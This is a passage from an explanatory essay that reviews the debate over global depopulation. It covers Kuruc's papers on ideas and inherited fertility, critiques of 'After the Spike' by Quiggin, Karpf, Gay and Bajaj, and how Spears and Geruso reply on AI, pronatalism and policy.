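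This distinction rarely appears in the public case against depopulation. In his 2026 essay, Kuruc writes that shrinking populations are likely to be poorer per person, citing Jones and *After the Spike* but not his own paper. This claim is consistent with his result if it refers to income at a given date, but many readers will probably take it to mean that depopulation makes people's lives worse.

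Kuruc thanks Spears, Geruso and Jones in the paper, but that doesn't show whether they agree with it. PWI lists the paper among its working papers, alongside an older abstract of the climate paper that describes non-rival innovation as an important effect of population growth. *After the Spike*, which appeared eight months after the November 2024 version, still credits non-rival ideas for people having better health care and tools than they did a few hundred years ago, in a passage Wise quotes in *Burn out fade away*. Kuruc's argument is consistent with that explanation, since people today benefit from all the person-years that came before them.

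## What do critics say, and how do Kuruc and his colleagues reply?

Kuruc has raised doubts about ideas from inside the group, while critics outside it have mostly attacked the forecast that decline will last for centuries and the political uses of the argument. Kuruc has replied to objections about large families and the environment. Spears and Geruso have answered others, mostly in interviews.

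### Large families may bring growth back

People from large families tend to have more children than average. In 2019, the researchers Collins and Page argued that the descendants of large families will therefore make up a growing share of the population and raise the birth rate again. *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a model of this kind. It assumes that world fertility would otherwise level off near the replacement rate, and that children inherit roughly 30 percent of the difference between their parents' fertility and the average. In the model, fertility starts rising around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, instead of 1.82.

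Kuruc replies in a short paper to which he, Samuel Arenberg and Spears contributed equally. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) accept that children resemble their parents and ask whether that is enough to prevent decline.

Their model has two types of women and counts only daughters, so one daughter per woman is exactly replacement. High-fertility women have F daughters each, where F is more than one. Low-fertility women have fewer than one. A daughter of a high-fertility woman keeps her mother's type with probability p and otherwise switches. If nobody switches the other way, the number of high-fertility women after t generations is

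(p × F)^t × the starting number.

The group shrinks whenever p × F is less than one, even though its members have more than enough children to replace themselves. A group with three daughters per woman, for example, has to keep more than a third of them to grow. When the group shrinks, the whole population shrinks too, because the low-fertility women cannot sustain their own numbers.

Decline is still possible if some women switch in the other direction. In the paper's example, high-fertility women average 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women average 0.33. Eighty percent of the first group's daughters and 75 percent of the second group's end up in the same group as their mothers. The population would shrink even though family sizes would be strongly correlated across generations.

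However, the paper's equations imply that the population would shrink by only about 1.3 percent per generation and take more than 1,500 years to halve. If the high-fertility group kept 82 percent of its daughters instead of 80, the population would grow. The example proves that inherited fertility does not guarantee growth, but it gives little evidence about whether growth or decline is more likely.

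Arenberg and colleagues use survey data from 48 countries with nearly 45 percent of the world's people and 60 percent of its births. They compare how many children women had by age 30, from those born in the early 1950s to those born in the late 1980s. The number fell in all but two countries. They also divide Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they live in a city, and find that fertility fell in every group.

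The same happened among religious Americans. Women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children over their lifetimes than women born in the 1940s, both among those who attend services and among those who do not. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. If F drops below one, the population declines even if the group keeps all its daughters.

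Arenberg and colleagues concede that a high-fertility group that few people leave could still appear. Galiani and Sosa found in *Composition Beats Collapse* (2025) that such groups persist and eventually make the total population grow. In their model, parents choose how many children to have and try to pass on their own traits. The model projects that Muslims will become the world's largest religious tradition over ten generations.

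The 2022 paper predates this model, but its Indian data are relevant. Half of the 16 groups were Muslim, and fertility fell in all of them. But fertility can fall for a long time and still stop above replacement. Ten generations is about 300 years, and nobody knows how many children religious families will have by then or how many of those children will stay religious.

### The danger may be too far away

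The economist John Quiggin reviewed *After the Spike* for the Australian magazine Inside Story in August 2025, and the review also appeared on the blog Crooked Timber. Quiggin (2025), in *If something can't go on forever, it will stop*, argues that falling numbers are unlikely to threaten civilization for about a thousand years, and that people would presumably act if they ever did. He sets the danger threshold at about 100 million people, the novelist Charlie Stross's estimate of what a modern civilization needs.

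Quiggin thinks a world population of one billion would be plenty. In the second half of the twentieth century, the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needs and produced most new technology, though their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. He adds that a world of a billion people could still have a city of ten million on every continent and leave half the planet to wildlife.

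Quiggin's thousand-year timeline depends on how low fertility falls. He expects the population to halve every century after 2100, roughly what would happen if world fertility settled near the current US rate. If fertility fell to East Asia's rate instead, projections by Spears and his co-authors imply that the population would fall to 100 million before 2500. That is much sooner than Quiggin expects, though it still leaves several centuries to respond.

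Spears rejects the idea that some number of people is enough. In a podcast interview with the journalist James Pethokoukis, he objected to settling for "good enough" and said what matters is whether people are making as much progress as they could. Kuruc's own work weakens this answer, because the average year of life may be no worse if a smaller population only makes the same discoveries later.

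Dave Karpf, who reviewed the book in his newsletter in 2025, objects to the forecast. He calls it futurism disguised as social science, and says he knows of no hundred-year prediction by an economist that has held up. He thinks Spears and Geruso put far too much trust in the statistical estimate that world fertility has a 90 percent chance of staying below replacement for centuries. He imagines 4.1 billion people in 2175 living among buildings meant for 10 billion, and finds it at least plausible that the extra space would lead them to have slightly more children.

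That much space would probably take longer to appear. In the depopulation path that Kuruc and his co-authors used for their climate paper, nearly 7 billion people are still alive in 2200. But Karpf's broader point holds, since no one has seen how people behave in a world whose population has been shrinking for generations. Geruso and Spears partly agree. Spears told Pethokoukis that the lack of an automatic stabilizer does not mean the population is definitely headed for zero. In their 2023 essay, they also treat the start of the decline as nearly certain and what follows as less certain.

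Karpf also denies that waiting does any harm. Carbon builds up in the air and makes climate change harder to address each year, but a generation that has few children does not stop the next one from having more. Spears and his co-authors found that a later recovery in fertility leaves a smaller final population, but they assumed that fertility rises only to replacement. If people later chose to have more children than that for a while, the population could recover. The lives missed in between would still be a loss to anyone who thinks additional good lives are valuable.

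Some economists think global fertility has already fallen below replacement. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) describes his research with Patrick Norrick, in which they argue that modern life has made it easier to remain childless and harder to have a third child. If they are right, the population could start to shrink before the 2080s, when the United Nations expects the decline to begin, but we could not infer from an earlier start how long the decline would last.

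### A smaller population may be welcome

Most people the United Nations surveyed in 2023 thought the world already had too many people, according to The Austin Chronicle. The advocacy group Population Connection thinks slower growth is good. Its *Population and the Economy* calls lower birth rates a welcome sign that women have more control over their lives, and points out that the US population is expected to grow from 338 million in 2025 to 370 million in the 2080s. Spears and Geruso would dispute little of this, since they too expect world population to grow for decades and support women's right to choose.

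Bajaj (2026) goes further in *The most appropriate response to falling birthrates?*, where she calls on governments to embrace the decline and redesign their economies for it. She criticizes the new US savings accounts that give $1,000 to each baby born through 2028, because the money is tiny compared with the cost of raising a child and the accounts help wealthy parents most. She also quotes the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants larger families, admitting that no country has reversed falling birth rates with generous family policies.

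The critics' most developed economic argument comes from Gay's *A shrinking population might actually be a good thing*, a newspaper column that the Overpopulation Project, an environmental research group, reposted in September 2026. Gay argues that rising productivity can make up for fewer workers. In 1870, half of Americans worked in farming to feed 38 million people. Now less than 2 percent do, and they feed 340 million. Gay asks why anyone should worry about a shrinking population unless productivity has stopped growing.

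Kuruc has answered the environmental side of this objection, arguing that the benefits of fewer people are much smaller than most people believe. Karpf complains that the book assumes governments will meet their climate targets. But the climate paper Kuruc co-wrote assumes only current policies in its main scenario and still finds that population makes little difference to warming.

The book partly agrees with the critics about aging. It describes changing retirement ages and public benefits as a fast way to balance government budgets and raising birth rates as a slow one, a point Quiggin notes with approval.

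Gay and Spears disagree about where productivity comes from. Gay looks forward to a smaller population in which each person gets a larger share of a growing economy. Spears told Pethokoukis that goods get produced only when enough people want them. A bakery has fixed costs, so it opens only where it will have enough customers. Developing a cure also has fixed costs, so it too depends on how many people want it.

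Gay's farming example doesn't settle this, because the US population grew about ninefold over the same period. His better evidence is the countries that became richer while their populations shrank in the first two decades of this century. But those countries could buy inventions from, and sell products to, a world whose population was still growing, an option no country will have if the whole world's population shrinks.

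### AI may do the missing work

Gay also argues that artificial intelligence should make people worry less about birth rates. He cites a 2026 survey in which business executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over three years and to cut jobs at their companies by 0.7 percent.

Pethokoukis put a stronger version to Spears, suggesting that a smaller population might manage well if robots do much of the work and every scientist has an AI assistant. Spears replied that assistants would make scientists more important. Many past technologies made people more productive instead of replacing them, and if AI does the same, each missing person is a greater loss to the world. On a September 2025 podcast from the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's research center, he and Geruso also discussed why AI and robots will not replace humans.

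Spears's argument works only if research with AI still requires people. If an AI assistant makes each scientist ten times as productive, losing a scientist means losing ten times as many discoveries. But if AI systems can do research on their own, the number of births no longer limits the number of ideas, and most of the economic case for more people disappears. Spears's reply does not cover this possibility. He also wants more people because he thinks their lives are good for them, whether or not anyone needs their work.

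### Musk and the pronatalists

On politics, Karpf complains that the book will help people its authors dislike. Pronatalism, the movement to raise birth rates, has supporters at the top of the US government, including Vice President JD Vance. Elon Musk, whose foundation gave the $10 million linked to PWI, often warns of population collapse. According to The Austin Chronicle, he said of the gift, "I care very much." Karpf points out that the authors thank the Musk Foundation in the acknowledgments but never discuss Musk or use the word "pronatalism".

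Spears and Geruso disagree with Musk's allies on several points, and with Musk on at least one. In 2025, Musk's Department of Government Efficiency shut down USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The agency had helped feed mothers in India, where Spears studies maternal nutrition, and had funded the Demographic and Health Surveys. Spears told the Chronicle that these surveys are the only source researchers have for India and other countries without complete birth records. Kuruc's paper on inherited fertility also drew its evidence from the surveys, across 48 countries. When asked what he would say to Musk, Spears said he would urge him to keep the surveys healthy.

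He also rejects the traditionalist explanations for low birth rates. He opposes abortion bans because he thinks forcing anyone to have a baby is wrong, and he says the bans do not change the long-run trend. The birth rate in Texas kept falling after the state banned nearly all abortions in 2022.

In *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Spears argues that religion has not kept birth rates up either. About 90 percent of Latin Americans tell pollsters they are Christian, yet the region's fertility rate is 1.8. Every US state is below two, including Utah. In India, almost everyone marries and women start having children at about 21, but fertility is still below replacement. These cases show that faith and early marriage are not enough to keep a population stable, though religion may still raise birth rates. Arenberg and colleagues note that religious Americans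 consistently have more children than other Americans.

The university magazine Life & Letters (2025) found no demands for massive families in the book. Karpf replies that every argument for a stable population supports a much larger one equally well, and I think he has found a real gap. If more good lives are better, a growing population is better than a steady one. Eden and Kuruc's model also predicts that slightly more people would mean higher incomes, unless natural resources become much scarcer. Spears and Geruso decline to name an ideal size.

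Kuruc and Spears have both stated that no funder influenced the climate paper. Kuruc's paper on ideas questions one of the main economic reasons for wanting more people, so it is hard to explain as a favor to a donor. Neither point rules out that donors could still influence which subjects researchers study.

### The book offers no policy

Karpf finds the book's ending naive. After rejecting government control and finding that financial incentives do little, Spears and Geruso urge readers to "aspire bigger" and trust that facts and arguments will eventually make stabilization a shared goal. Karpf answers that humanity can choose a course only through politics, which the book barely discusses.

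Quiggin supports policies that make it easier to raise a family, but he doubts they would lead to larger families, and he does not think people should worry about having too few children. Women in most developed countries have between 0.75 and 0.9 surviving daughters each, whatever their government's family policies. The two exceptions he names are South Korea, where fertility is very low, and Israel, where it is just above replacement.

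Spears told Pethokoukis that it is too early to propose laws, because the public has not yet agreed that stabilization would be better and researchers have not found a policy that reliably achieves it. He compared this to climate change six decades ago, when leading scientists already knew about the problem but anyone who called for an immediate end to the internal combustion engine would have been ridiculed. Decades of research helped instead, by producing cheap solar panels and batteries.

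On November 23, 2026, the New York Times published an essay by Geruso on the subject, which the news site RealClearPolitics lists as *Depopulation Forces Hard Choices. We're Not Prepared*.

Karpf proposes his own policies, including universal preschool, generous parental leave and cheaper housing. He supports them because they would help parents now, even if birth rates did not change. Spears wants something similar. He told Pethokoukis that people who decide against having children are not necessarily making a mistake, but society may be making one by leaving so much of the cost of raising the next generation to parents, especially mothers.
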